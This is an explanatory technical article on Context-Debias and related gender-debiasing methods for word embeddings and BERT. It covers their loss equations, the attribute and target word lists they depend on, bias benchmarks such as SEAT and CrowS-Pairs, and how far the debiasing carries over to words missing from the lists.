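# Word lists in Context-Debias and similar debiasing methods, and how far they limit generalisation

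## What does it mean to remove gender bias from a language model's word representations?

Gender debiasing techniques weaken the stereotyped associations between words and genders that a language model learns from its training text. A model trained on news or web pages tends to represent "nurse" as closer to "she" than to "he", and "captain" as closer to "he", although neither word is gendered by definition. Debiasing changes the model, its data or its outputs so that such words are equally associated with both genders. Many of the techniques require someone to list in advance which words count as gendered and which should be neutral. *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings* (Kaneko and Bollegala, 2021) introduced one of these, Context-Debias, for language models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018.

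### Embeddings and their geometry

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a model uses to represent a word. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) worked mainly with embeddings that the word2vec algorithm had computed from Google News articles. These embeddings covered 3 million words and phrases, with 300 numbers for each. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and differences between vectors often correspond to relations between words. For example, "man" minus "woman" nearly equals "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic also produced stereotypes, such as "man" minus "woman" roughly matching "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

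The basic way to compare two vectors is the dot product, which is found by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the results. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths, which puts it on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). For vectors of length 1, the two measures are equal. When the dot product is zero, the vectors are orthogonal, which means they are at right angles and neither has any component along the other.

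A made-up example with two numbers per word shows how this relates to gender. Let "she" be (0.6, 0.8), "he" (−0.6, 0.8) and "nurse" (0.28, 0.96), all of length 1. The dot product of "nurse" with "she" is 0.28 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.936, and with "he" it is 0.600. The difference between "she" and "he" points along the first axis, and "nurse" has a component of 0.28 in that direction. Setting this component to zero and stretching the result back to length 1 gives (0, 1), whose dot product with both pronouns is 0.8.

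The edited "nurse" is still fairly similar to both "she" and "he". Bolukbasi and colleagues accept this because all three words refer to people; they consider the embedding biased when the two similarities are unequal. Being orthogonal to the difference between "she" and "he" requires only that a word's dot products with the two be equal. Context-Debias trains towards the stronger condition that both dot products are zero, which would make the word orthogonal to each of them.

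Word2vec embeddings are static, so a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. BERT and similar models produce contextual embeddings, in which the vector for "nurse" depends on the rest of the sentence and differs between layers of the network. Kaneko and Bollegala give several reasons why contextual embeddings are harder to debias. There is no single vector to edit, and a word can carry a bias in some sentences and not in others. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters (the network's adjustable numbers), and nobody can readily tell which of them produce the bias of a particular word. Retraining such a model from scratch is also expensive, so a practical method has to work on a model that has already been trained.

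### The gender direction

The idea that gender corresponds to a direction comes from work on static embeddings. Bolukbasi and colleagues used ten pairs of words whose definitions differ mainly in gender, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John. They used several pairs because any one pair is a noisy guide. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation, and "grandfather" has a legal sense that "grandmother" lacks. They subtracted one embedding from the other within each pair, then applied principal component analysis to the ten differences. This standard technique finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation, far more than any direction does in a set of random vectors, and they took it as the gender direction, $g$.

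They also checked the pairs against human judgement. Crowdworkers in the United States suggested words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words that carry a gender stereotype, such as "sewing". They then assigned each word the gender of whichever member of a pair it lay closer to. This matched the crowdworkers' judgement for 75% to 93% of the words, depending on the pair and the kind of word.

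Once there is a direction, the bias of a single word becomes a number. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Reducing Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, a companion workshop paper, computed it for more than 200 common professions by projecting each one onto the difference between "he" and "she":

$$\frac{v \cdot (v_{he} - v_{she})}{\lVert v_{he} - v_{she} \rVert}$$

Here $v$ is the profession's embedding and the double bars stand for length. The sign of the result shows which gender the embedding links to the profession, and its size shows how strong the link is. In the main paper, the corresponding scores for occupations agreed moderately with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are (a rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement).

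The removal procedure in the main paper, hard debiasing, has two steps after the direction is known. The first, neutralising, subtracts from every word that ought to be neutral its component along $g$ and rescales the remainder to length 1:

$$w' = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

This is the operation that the toy example performed on "nurse". Where researchers suspect that bias occupies several directions, they subtract the component along each. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes a software package of debiasing methods, gives the general form for a representation $h$ and mutually orthogonal bias directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$ of length 1:

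$$h_{proj} = h - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \langle h, v_i \rangle\, v_i$$

The angle brackets are another notation for the dot product.

The second step, equalising, adjusts gendered pairs so that both members lie at the same distance from every neutralised word. Afterwards "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandfather" as to "grandmother". But equalising also erases legitimate differences. For example, a model should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to the same phrase with "grandmother". For such cases Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a softer variant that removes less bias but stays closer to the original embedding.

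Hard debiasing removes gender from words like "receptionist" but keeps it in words like "queen" and "sister", so it needs a way to sort words into these two groups. Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed for either a list or a classifier that sorts the vocabulary automatically. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that if the classifier wrongly sorts a stereotyped word into the gendered group, that word is not debiased at all.

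A single direction is also an approximation. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) found that dozens to hundreds of mutually orthogonal directions carry information about gender in static embeddings. A word can therefore have no component along $g$ and still carry its stereotype along the others. Traces of this can appear in the similarities between supposedly neutral words. In the original Google News embedding, "receptionist" lay much closer to "softball" than to "football". Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction, so neutralising would not remove the other third.

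### Attribute words, target words and three points of intervention

Later work named the two groups of words. Kaneko and Bollegala use "attribute words" for words that name or mark the protected group, such as "she", "woman", "he" and "man". They use "target words" for words that are expected to be neutral but may carry a stereotype, such as "doctor", "nurse" and "professor". Other papers call target words "stereotype words".

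In *How Far Can It Go?*, Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023) sort debiasing methods for pretrained models by what they change. Pre-processing changes the training data, in-processing changes the training procedure, and post-processing changes the model's output, which here includes the embeddings it produces. They chose one popular method to represent each category.

Their pre-processing example is counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training sentences with the attribute words swapped and trains the model on the enlarged text. For example, a sentence about a man who founded a church is repeated with a woman as the founder. Their in-processing example is Context-Debias, which continues training a finished model with a penalty that pushes the embeddings of listed target words towards orthogonality with those of listed attribute words. Their post-processing example is SentenceDebias,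 which Liang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* to extend hard debiasing to whole sentences. It estimates the bias directions from sentences that contain attribute words, then subtracts the component along those directions from each new sentence's embedding.

Two other methods appear often in the literature. Iterative nullspace projection, a post-processing method from Ravfogel and colleagues, trains a simple classifier to predict gender from the embeddings, removes the directions the classifier uses, and repeats this until no such classifier does better than chance. Dropout regularisation, an in-processing method, raises the rate at which training randomly switches off parts of the network. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applied this general remedy for overfitting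 to gender bias. It needs no word list.

The three-way division is a convention, and *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of the field, uses four stages instead, with a separate one for methods that alter how a trained model computes its answers. The label "in-processing" can also mislead when applied to Context-Debias, because the method keeps the model's original training unchanged and adds a further round (fine-tuning) that takes comparatively little computation.

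### Where the bias is measured

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model for a particular task, such as assigning an occupation to a written biography, and bias can appear before or after fine-tuning. Intrinsic bias is bias in the pretrained model's representations or word predictions. Downstream bias, which Tokpo and colleagues call extrinsic, is bias in the decisions of the system built on that model. In the biography task, for example, the system might correctly identify different shares of female and male surgeons. Reducing intrinsic bias does not guarantee a reduction in downstream bias.

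The Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, measures intrinsic bias. May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted it from a test for static embeddings. Let $F$ be a set of female attribute words and $M$ a set of male ones. The association of a target word $w$ with gender is its average cosine similarity to the first set minus its average cosine similarity to the second:

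$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \cos(w, f) - \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \cos(w, m)$$

With "she" and "he" as the only attribute words, the "nurse" of the toy example scores 0.936 − 0.600 = 0.336 before the edit and zero after it. SEAT then compares two groups of target words, say stereotypically female occupations $X$ and stereotypically male ones $Y$. It adds up the associations in each group and takes the difference:

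$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

Papers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the two groups' mean associations divided by the standard deviation of the associations across all the target words. Zero means no measured difference. To get contextual embeddings, May and colleagues put each word into bland sentences such as "This is a nurse" and compared the embeddings of the sentences, whereas Tokpo and colleagues compared the embeddings of the words inside them. Papers also differ in which words they call "targets" and which they call "attributes". For example, some of May and colleagues' tests treat male and female names as the targets and words about career and family as the attributes.

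May and colleagues themselves warned against drawing strong conclusions from a low score, because SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that there is none. Some of their results were also hard to interpret. For BERT, the link between gender and mathematics versus art was highly significant, but the nearly equivalent link between gender and science versus art was not. They concluded that a bias found with SEAT may not extend to words and sentences outside the test.

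Other intrinsic measures can show an increase in bias when SEAT shows a decrease. When Tokpo and colleagues applied Context-Debias to the large version of BERT, the SEAT effect size fell from 1.675 to 0.260. But a second score, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to male and female words in a template such as "_ is a doctor", rose from 1.301 to 1.650.

*CrowS-Pairs* tests a model's word predictions rather than comparing embeddings. Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers in the United States to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. One pair describes a discovery that nobody would expect from a "female" astrophysicist in one sentence and a "male" one in the other. The benchmark has 1,508 pairs on nine kinds of bias, 262 of them on gender. To score a sentence, the procedure hides the words that both versions share, one at a time,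 and adds up the log probabilities that the model assigns to them given the rest of the sentence. Names and group terms stay visible, so a name does not lower the score just because it is rare. The result is the percentage of pairs in which the more stereotypical sentence scores higher, and the ideal is 50%. For the smaller version of BERT, it was 60.5% overall and 58.0% on gender.

With only 262 gender pairs, the score has a standard error of about three percentage points, so a small improvement after debiasing could be due to chance. A model can also approach 50% by becoming worse at language, since random guessing would score 50%. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, found that better scores on CrowS-Pairs and a similar benchmark often came with worse language modelling, which made it hard to say whether the debiasing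 had worked. Unlike Nangia and colleagues, they scored each pair by the probability of the words that differ, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that short, isolated sentences cannot capture biases that emerge over a longer passage.

### The claim about word lists

Tokpo and colleagues say that Context-Debias and other in-processing techniques need predefined sets of attribute and target words before training, and that this "may not be effective for words outside these sets". The claim that all these techniques need word lists is too broad if dropout regularisation counts as in-processing. The claim about effectiveness is a prediction about stereotyped words missing from the lists.

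Tokpo and colleagues offered the prediction as an observation and did not test it directly. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell female from male attribute words by their embeddings, then applied it to stereotype words to find out how much gender information remained after debiasing. But they took those stereotype words from Kaneko and Bollegala's list, so they could not compare listed stereotype words with unlisted ones. They also suggested that the list's limited length may explain why Context-Debias did little for fairness in text classification, but they ran no experiment with a longer or different list.

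## How does Context-Debias work, and where do the word lists enter?

Context-Debias continues training a pretrained model on sentences that contain words from two lists. The extra training aims to remove the association with gender from target words such as "nurse" and to otherwise preserve what the model learned about language in pretraining. Kaneko and Bollegala give each goal its own term in the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the model's parameters. Both terms are sums over listed words and the sentences that contain them, so we can partly predict from the equations what will happen to words outside the lists, a question that Tokpo and colleagues raised but did not test.

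### From two lists to a set of training sentences

The user of Context-Debias first chooses a list of attribute words, $V_a$, and a list of target words, $V_t$. For their experiments, Kaneko and Bollegala took feminine and masculine words that Zhao and colleagues had compiled in 2018, and stereotype words from their own 2019 work. Joniak and Aizawa used the same lists in their independent implementation of the method, described in *Gender Biases and Where to Find Them* (2022).

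A contextual model computes a word's embedding from the sentence it appears in, so the next step is to find sentences containing the listed words. Kaneko and Bollegala searched the News-commentary-v15 corpus and extracted 11,023 sentences with feminine words, 42,489 with masculine words and 34,148 with stereotype words. They discarded training sentences of more than 128 tokens (words or word fragments) and set aside 1,000 sentences of each kind as development data.

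To avoid ambiguity, they also left out sentences with more than one attribute word or more than one target word, such as "The king thanked his brother", which has three attribute words. It is unclear from their description how they handled sentences with one word of each kind, such as "The nurse said she was tired".

In the equations, $\Omega(w)$ is the set of sentences extracted for the word $w$. A listed word that never occurs in the corpus has no sentences, so it has no effect on training. A target word with 500 sentences contributes a hundred times as many terms to the loss as one with five. The effect of a list therefore depends on the corpus as well as on the words in the list.

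### A fixed vector for each attribute word

The embedding of "she" differs from sentence to sentence, but the method needs a stable point of comparison. Kaneko and Bollegala therefore average the embeddings of each attribute word $a$ over all its sentences, separately for each layer $i$ of the network:

$$v_i(a) = \frac{E_i(a, x_1) + E_i(a, x_2) + \dots + E_i(a, x_n)}{n}$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the sentences in $\Omega(a)$, and $E_i(a, x)$ is the embedding of $a$ in sentence $x$ at layer $i$. If the model splits a word into several tokens, Context-Debias first averages the embeddings of the tokens. The idea of averaging over contexts comes from Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, who found in 2020 that it was the best way to turn contextual embeddings into static ones.

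An average over few sentences still reflects the details of those sentences. *ADEPT* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) presents a different debiasing method that uses similar averages, and it drops attribute words with fewer than 30 sentences as unreliable. Kaneko and Bollegala describe no such threshold. Their method does give each attribute word one vector per layer, however common the word is, so the surplus of masculine sentences gives masculine words no extra weight at this step.

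### The penalty on association with gender

The first term of the loss compares target words with these fixed vectors. For layer $i$ it is

$$L_i = \sum_{t \in V_t} \sum_{x \in \Omega(t)} \sum_{a \in V_a} \bigl( v_i(a) \cdot E_i(t, x) \bigr)^2$$

To compute it, one takes the dot product of the target word's embedding with every attribute vector, for each sentence that contains a target word, then squares the results and adds them up. Squaring prevents positive and negative products from cancelling out and gives large products disproportionate weight. The sum is zero only if every target embedding is orthogonal to every attribute vector.

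The formula pairs every target word with every attribute word, so "nurse" is paired with "he" and "uncle" as well as "she" and "aunt". It does not use the division of attribute words into feminine and masculine, so moving "uncle" to the feminine list by mistake would not change $L_i$.

The dot product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as the angle between them, so shortening a target embedding lowers the loss even if its direction stays the same. A low $L_i$ is therefore weaker evidence of orthogonality than a low cosine similarity would be.

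### The penalty on drift

With the first term alone, training could make the model useless, for instance by shrinking every embedding to zero. The second term, a regulariser, penalises departures from the original model:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \sum_{x \in S_a} \sum_{w \in x} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl\lVert E_i(w, x) - E_i^{\text{pre}}(w, x) \bigr\rVert^2$$

Here $S_a$ is the set of all sentences extracted for attribute words, $N$ is the number of layers, and $E_i^{\text{pre}}$ is the embedding in the model before debiasing. The term adds up the squared distances between the old and new embeddings of every word in these sentences, including words like "the" and "said" as well as the attribute word itself.

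The drift penalty does not cover the sentences that Kaneko and Bollegala extracted for target words. This lets training change the target words but leaves the other words in those sentences unprotected. Yang and colleagues, in their own method, applied the penalty to both sets of sentences. The imbalance in the corpus matters here because about four-fifths of the protected sentences in Kaneko and Bollegala's experiments contain a masculine word.

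### Weights and training settings

The total loss is a weighted sum of the two terms:

$$L = \alpha L_i + \beta L_{\text{reg}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Kaneko and Bollegala chose $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.8$ after trying values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. The two terms add up different quantities over different numbers of words, so their sizes differ before any weighting, and the weights therefore don't mean that preserving the model matters four times as much as debiasing it.

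The remaining settings were a learning rate of 0.00005, which controls the size of each adjustment, and batches of 32 sentences. Kaneko and Bollegala tuned the method on development data for SEAT-6, which measures how strongly male and female names are associated with career and family. They also report SEAT-6 among their results, so it is a less independent check than the other two tests, SEAT-7 (mathematics versus arts) and SEAT-8 (science versus arts). All the experiments ran on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

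### Variants by word and by layer

The method has six versions, because the user makes two choices. One is which words to penalise. Token-level debiasing uses $L_i$ as given above, with only the target word in each sentence. Sentence-level debiasing applies the same penalty to every word in the sentence:

$$\sum_{t \in V_t} \sum_{x \in \Omega(t)} \sum_{w \in x} \sum_{a \in V_a} \bigl( v_i(a) \cdot E_i(w, x) \bigr)^2$$

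The other choice is whether to compute the penalty at the first layer, the last layer or all layers. A penalty on the last layer alone can still change the parameters of earlier layers, because the last layer's output depends on them.

Kaneko and Bollegala recommend token-level debiasing across all layers. On the smaller version of BERT, it reduced the SEAT-6 effect size from 1.04 to 0.68, whereas sentence-level debiasing across all layers raised it to 1.13. They suggest that token-level training works better because it adjusts the target word directly. On SEAT-8, however, the sentence-level version did best, with an effect size of 0.12, compared with 0.60 for the token-level version and 0.81 for the original model. The average score on five general language tasks fell from 75.8 to 69.9 with the sentence-level version and to 74.9 with the token-level version.

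The case for debiasing all layers rests partly on a separate measurement, the average of the SEAT scores from every layer. For BERT at token level, the average SEAT-6 score was 0.44 after debiasing all layers, 0.52 after debiasing only the first and 0.56 after debiasing only the last.

Joniak and Aizawa obtained a much weaker result from the recommended version. In their implementation, which trained for five epochs (passes through the data) with batches of 128, the SEAT-6 score fell only from 1.04 to 1.02. They attributed differences from the original figures to the random seed, which fixes the random elements of a training run. If that is right, the effect varies considerably in size between runs, and figures from any single run should be read with caution.

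They also tried a new variant that applies the penalty to layers 1 to 4. They evaluated it on StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model chooses between stereotypical, anti-stereotypical and unrelated ways of completing a text. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the stereotypical option over the anti-stereotypical one, with 50 as the ideal. At sentence level, the gender score fell from 62.8 to 53.5 with the variant and to 56.9 with all layers. But SEAT-8 rose slightly with the variant, from 0.81 to 0.92, so which version is best again depends on the measure.

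### Three jobs for two lists

The attribute list defines gender for training. A pretrained model has no component labelled "gender", so the loss represents gender only through the vectors $v_i(a)$. If the list contained no given names, for example, no term in the loss would measure the similarity between "nurse" and "Mary". That similarity could still fall, but only to the extent that "Mary" resembles words on the list.

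The target list selects the words whose embeddings training should change. The procedure does not check whether these words are biased to begin with, so it penalises a listed word even if that word is equally close to "he" and "she". It applies no penalty to words missing from the list, even strongly stereotyped ones.

The attribute list also selects the sentences in $S_a$, where the model's original embeddings are protected. A word unrelated to gender, such as "inflation", is directly protected only if it occurs in a sentence with an attribute word.

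In these roles, the lists replace labelled data. Joniak and Aizawa count it as an advantage that the method needs very little annotation, since nobody has to mark individual sentences as biased or neutral. The drawback is that what counts as gender, which words should be neutral and which text to preserve all depend on a few hundred words.

### What happens to an unlisted word?

Suppose that "midwife" is missing from the target list. In token-level debiasing, no term of $L_i$ contains its embedding, so the loss does not measure its association with gender. Training can still change the embedding through parameters that "midwife" shares with listed words. Most of BERT's parameters belong to layers that process every word, so an adjustment that moves the embedding of "nurse" will usually move that of "midwife" too. If the model splits a rare unlisted word into fragments, the word may also share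 a fragment with a listed word, so training can change its embedding that way too.

Words that the model processes in similar ways will plausibly move in similar directions. But the objective does not reward moving "midwife" away from "she", and it does not correct the movement if it is too small or in the wrong direction.

The regulariser can also work against debiasing. If the corpus contains "The midwife said she was ready", the word "she" puts the sentence in the protected set. Any change in the embedding of "midwife" in that sentence then raises $L_{\text{reg}}$, even one that would weaken its association with women. The same conflict would arise for a listed word such as "nurse" if sentences with one attribute word and one target word remain in the data. These conflicts follow from the equations, but experiments would be needed to show how much they matter in practice.

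Sentence-level debiasing does apply directly to some unlisted words. If "midwife" occurs in a sentence with "nurse", it receives the same penalty as "nurse", and so does every other word in the sentence, whether or not it is associated with gender.

Joniak and Aizawa showed that changes to shared parameters can account for much of the debiasing effect. They froze all of BERT's original parameters and used the Context-Debias loss to train only a set of gates, which switch off blocks of weights in the attention heads. Attention heads let the embedding of one word draw on the other words in the sentence, and they process every word with the same weights, so training could not change "nurse" alone. In one configuration, SEAT-6 still fell from 1.04 to 0.43 and the StereoSet score from 62.8 to 53.4. The average score on general language tasks also dropped, from 79.3 to 65.4, and results varied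 with the size of the blocks. The experiment did not compare listed words with unlisted ones, so it shows only that debiasing can work through shared parameters, not how much it affects unlisted words.

### Orthogonal to both words, or only to their difference?

Hard debiasing removes only the component of a word's vector that lies along the difference between masculine and feminine words. Context-Debias trains towards a stronger condition, in which the vector is orthogonal to the vector of each of those words.

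The stronger condition can remove more than gender, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the three axes represent person, gender and medicine, with "he" = (1, 1, 0), "she" = (1, −1, 0) and "nurse" = (2, −1, 3). The difference between "he" and "she" is (0, 2, 0), which lies entirely on the gender axis. Removing that component from "nurse" leaves (2, 0, 3), which is equally similar to both pronouns and still represents a person who works in medicine. The stronger condition, orthogonality to each pronoun, requires the first two entries to be zero. That leaves (0, 0, 3), so "nurse" loses its person component as well as its gender component.

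| Version of "nurse" | Vector | Dot product with "he" | Dot product with "she" | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, −1, 3) | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Difference removed | (2, 0, 3) | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Orthogonal to both | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is what "nurse" contributes to $L_i$. Removing the whole difference between the genders reduces it only from 10 to 8, because most of the penalty comes from content that "he" and "she" have in common. This holds for any pair of words. Let $m$ and $f$ be the masculine and feminine vectors and $e$ the target embedding. Write $c = (m + f)/2$ for what the pair shares and $d = (m - f)/2$ for half their difference. Then

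$$(m \cdot e)^2 + (f \cdot e)^2 = 2\,(c \cdot e)^2 + 2\,(d \cdot e)^2$$

For "nurse" the two parts are 8 and 2. Only the second concerns a difference between the genders.

Real attribute lists contain many pairs, and each linearly independent vector rules out another dimension for the target words. The smaller version of BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so a few hundred attribute vectors could in principle exclude target words from a few hundred of its dimensions. Those would include much of what "uncle", "queen" and "monk" mean apart from their gender.

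Training moves towards this limit but does not reach it, because the regulariser penalises drift and all words share parameters. In the toy example, if the drift penalty applied to "nurse" itself, with weights of 0.2 on the debiasing loss and 0.8 on the penalty, the total loss would be lowest at about (1.33, −0.67, 3). The person and gender components would each shrink by a third, and "nurse" would remain closer to "she" than to "he". The actual regulariser applies to attribute sentences, so the real balance will differ.

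Measurements on trained models also show a partial effect. In the larger version of BERT, a probe by Tokpo and colleagues assigned stereotype words to the expected gender 78% of the time before Context-Debias and 62% afterwards, where chance is 50%. These words were on the method's lists, so it targeted them directly.

Kaneko and Bollegala plotted the similarity of each stereotype word to feminine words and to masculine words. They scaled both scores so that one matches the similarity among gendered words. Before debiasing, the stereotype words lay close to one, which they interpreted as meaning the words were highly gender-specific. For BERT, debiasing moved the words towards zero overall. But a word can score highly on both scales merely because it refers to a person, so neither the plot nor the loss separates gender from the content that feminine and masculine words share.

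Yang and colleagues argue that Context-Debias removes the whole meaning of the attribute words from neutral words, when it only needs to remove the difference between the genders. Their plot of the debiased embeddings shows neutral and gendered words splitting into two distant groups. The gap between "he" and "she" becomes negligible only compared with the distance between these groups.

Yang and colleagues also report a loss of language ability in the larger version of BERT. StereoSet includes a language modelling score, which measures how often a model rates a meaningful completion as more likely than an unrelated one. On 149 examples about gendered words such as "bride" and "stepfather", the score fell only from 86.3 to 84.4 after Context-Debias. On the full set of 5,770 examples, which also covers groups such as races and religions, it fell from 84.2 to 58.0. One would expect this pattern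 if the regulariser mainly protects text about gendered words. However, Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and they reused settings that Kaneko and Bollegala had chosen for smaller models. Kaneko and Bollegala found only a small loss on general tasks with the smaller BERT, which suggests that the damage is not inevitable.

Other training objectives impose the weaker condition. *RedditBias* (2021) describes a loss for conversational models that uses half the difference between the two vectors in each pair, the quantity $d$ above. The loss penalises stereotypical words for having components along the most prominent directions among these differences. Yang and colleagues compute how near each neutral word lies to the average masculine embedding and to the average feminine one, then penalise differences between the two patterns. Neither objective would penalise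 the vector (2, 0, 3).

The weaker condition can also remove useful information. In the toy example, gender has its own axis, but a learned gender direction may overlap with other content. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025), which concerns models that combine images and text, notes that projection may remove content a task needs if that content is partly entangled with the protected attribute. If the difference between "he" and "she" had a component on the medicine axis, removing that direction from "nurse" would also change its medical meaning.

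### The 2019 method for static embeddings

The squared dot product comes from Kaneko and Bollegala's earlier method for static embeddings, described in *Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019). They wanted to remove stereotypes without losing legitimate associations, such as "beard" with men or "bikini" with women. They divided words into four groups: feminine (223 examples), masculine (223), neutral (1,031) and stereotypical (166, all professions).

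The method passes every word's embedding through a small neural network, the encoder, which produces a debiased version. A second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct the original embedding from the debiased one, so that the encoder cannot discard too much information. Two further networks predict how feminine and how masculine a word is, which encourages the encoder to keep gender information in the feminine and masculine words. The stereotypes are the job of the remaining term. It uses a gender direction averaged over a set $P$ of feminine and masculine pairs:

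$$v_g = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(f, m) \in P} \bigl( E(m) - E(f) \bigr), \qquad L_g = \sum_{w \in V_n \cup V_s} \bigl( v_g \cdot E(w) \bigr)^2$$

In this formula, $E(w)$ is the encoder's output for the word $w$, and $V_n$ and $V_s$ are the neutral and stereotypical words. Because the encoder changes during training, Context-Debias recalculates $v_g$ after each pass through the data.

The loss $L_g$ has the same form as $L_i$ in Context-Debias, but it compares target words with one averaged difference. The toy "nurse" would satisfy $L_g$ at (2, 0, 3) and keep its "person" content. In 2021 Kaneko and Bollegala instead required that a target embedding contain no information related to a protected attribute, which they wrote as a separate dot product with each attribute word. This change removed the need for matched pairs and a separate list of neutral words, but it also penalised the content that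 men and women share.

The 2019 reconstruction term protects the whole vocabulary of 322,636 words, whereas the Context-Debias regulariser protects only words that appear in attribute sentences. Full coverage is easy in a static model because each word has a single vector. In a contextual model, a word's embedding changes with the sentence, so any drift penalty has to use a sample of text.

The older method had a modest effect on its own. Kaneko and Bollegala tested it on SemBias, a set of questions about which of four word pairs best matches the difference between "he" and "she". The share of answers that were pairs gendered by definition, such as waiter/waitress, rose from 80.2% to 84.3%, while the share that were stereotyped pairs fell from 10.9% to 8.0%.

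### Why the objective needs a list

If the target list is empty, $L_i$ has no terms and training has nothing to debias. If the attribute list is empty, both $L_i$ and $L_{\text{reg}}$ vanish, since there are no vectors to compare with and no sentences to protect. Even Kaneko and Bollegala's baseline with randomly chosen words drew those words from the two lists.

One could avoid writing a target list by treating every word outside the attribute list as a target. The penalty would then apply to "beard" and "bikini" as well as to "nurse" and "engineer". To prevent this, someone would have to write a list of exceptions.

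The attribute list is harder to replace. The orthogonality condition needs a set of vectors that represent gender, and nothing in the pretrained model's parameters identifies them, so that information has to come from outside the model. Texts labelled with the gender of the person they describe could provide it, but Context-Debias as published needs a word list because $v_i(a)$ is an average over the occurrences of a particular word.

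## What is on the lists, and how much do results depend on the words chosen?

Context-Debias defines gender with one word list and stereotypes with another, so a strange entry on either list becomes part of the training objective, and both lists have some. Kaneko and Bollegala ran one experiment relevant to how much the choice of words matters, a control with randomly assigned words. Most of the other evidence comes from studies that use word lists to measure bias rather than remove it.

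### Where the words come from

The attribute words come from *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, by Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018). They wanted words that are gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "waitress", and they treated profession names such as "doctor" and "nurse" as neutral. They published the words in the code repository *GN-GloVe*, named after their method.

The feminine and masculine words are listed in pairs, as shown in the excerpt reprinted in *Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021), a study of word lists for measuring bias. Many of the pairs are straightforward, such as "actress" and "actor". Others are looser, such as "dowry" and "brideprice", or "menopause" and "andropause". The masculine list pairs "governors" with "governesses", although a governess teaches children in a private household and a governor may be a woman.

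Bolukbasi and colleagues separated gendered from neutral words differently. They started from dictionary definitions in the lexical database WordNet and filtered the results, which left 218 gender-specific words. They had to filter because a definition can mention gender even when the word itself is not gendered. "Mating", for example, is defined as the pairing of a male and a female. They admitted that the choice was partly subjective. When in doubt, they classed a word as neutral, as they did with "vest", which WordNet defines as a men's undergarment.

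*Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) describes a debiasing method for static embeddings that uses a broad definition of gendered words. It preserves the gender of names, pronouns and words like "beard" and "bikini", then debiases the rest of the vocabulary, including "sky" and "keyboard" as well as "nurse". A narrower definition would treat "bikini" as a neutral item of clothing.

The origin of the target words is less clear. In 2019 Kaneko and Bollegala described their stereotype list as 166 professions compiled by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and their 2021 paper cites the 2019 one as the source of its list. But the words Tokpo and colleagues later printed from the Context-Debias lists include "pink", "flower" and "strong", which are not professions. Either the list changed between the two papers or the description was inaccurate.

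### Unexpected entries

Tokpo and colleagues printed only the words that the model's tokeniser keeps whole, because words split into fragments are harder to handle in their tests. Even this subset contains a wide mixture:

| List | Typical entries | Less expected entries |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine attribute words | she, mother, niece, actress | cow, convent, dowry, feminism, lesbian |
| Masculine attribute words | he, father, nephew, husband | deer, lion, beard, governor, tailor, gay |
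| Feminine stereotypes | nurse, nanny, receptionist | pink, flower, chairperson, maid |
| Masculine stereotypes | engineer, carpenter, captain | terrorist, strong, baseball, clergy |

Restricting the subset to whole words also unbalances it. With repeats removed, it has about 75 feminine attribute words and 115 masculine ones. "Policeman", "businessman" and "congressman" appear without their feminine counterparts, presumably because the tokeniser splits the rarer feminine forms. This imbalance affects the tests by Tokpo and colleagues more than Context-Debias, which can average over the fragments of a split word.

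The Context-Debias loss has the same number of terms for every attribute word, so "lion" has as many as "he". The printed masculine words include nine forms of animal names (such as "stallion", "rooster" and "bulls") but only four pronouns ("he", "him", "his" and "himself"), so the loss has more terms for male animals than for masculine pronouns. When training makes "warrior" less similar to "lion", it may remove an association with ferocity that has little to do with gender.

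Titles of nobility and royalty raise a similar problem. Thirteen of the printed masculine words are forms of titles such as "king", "duke" and "emperor". Several masculine stereotype words, including "captain", "colonel" and "chancellor", also denote rank. Making these words orthogonal to "emperor" would remove part of their meaning as well as their association with men.

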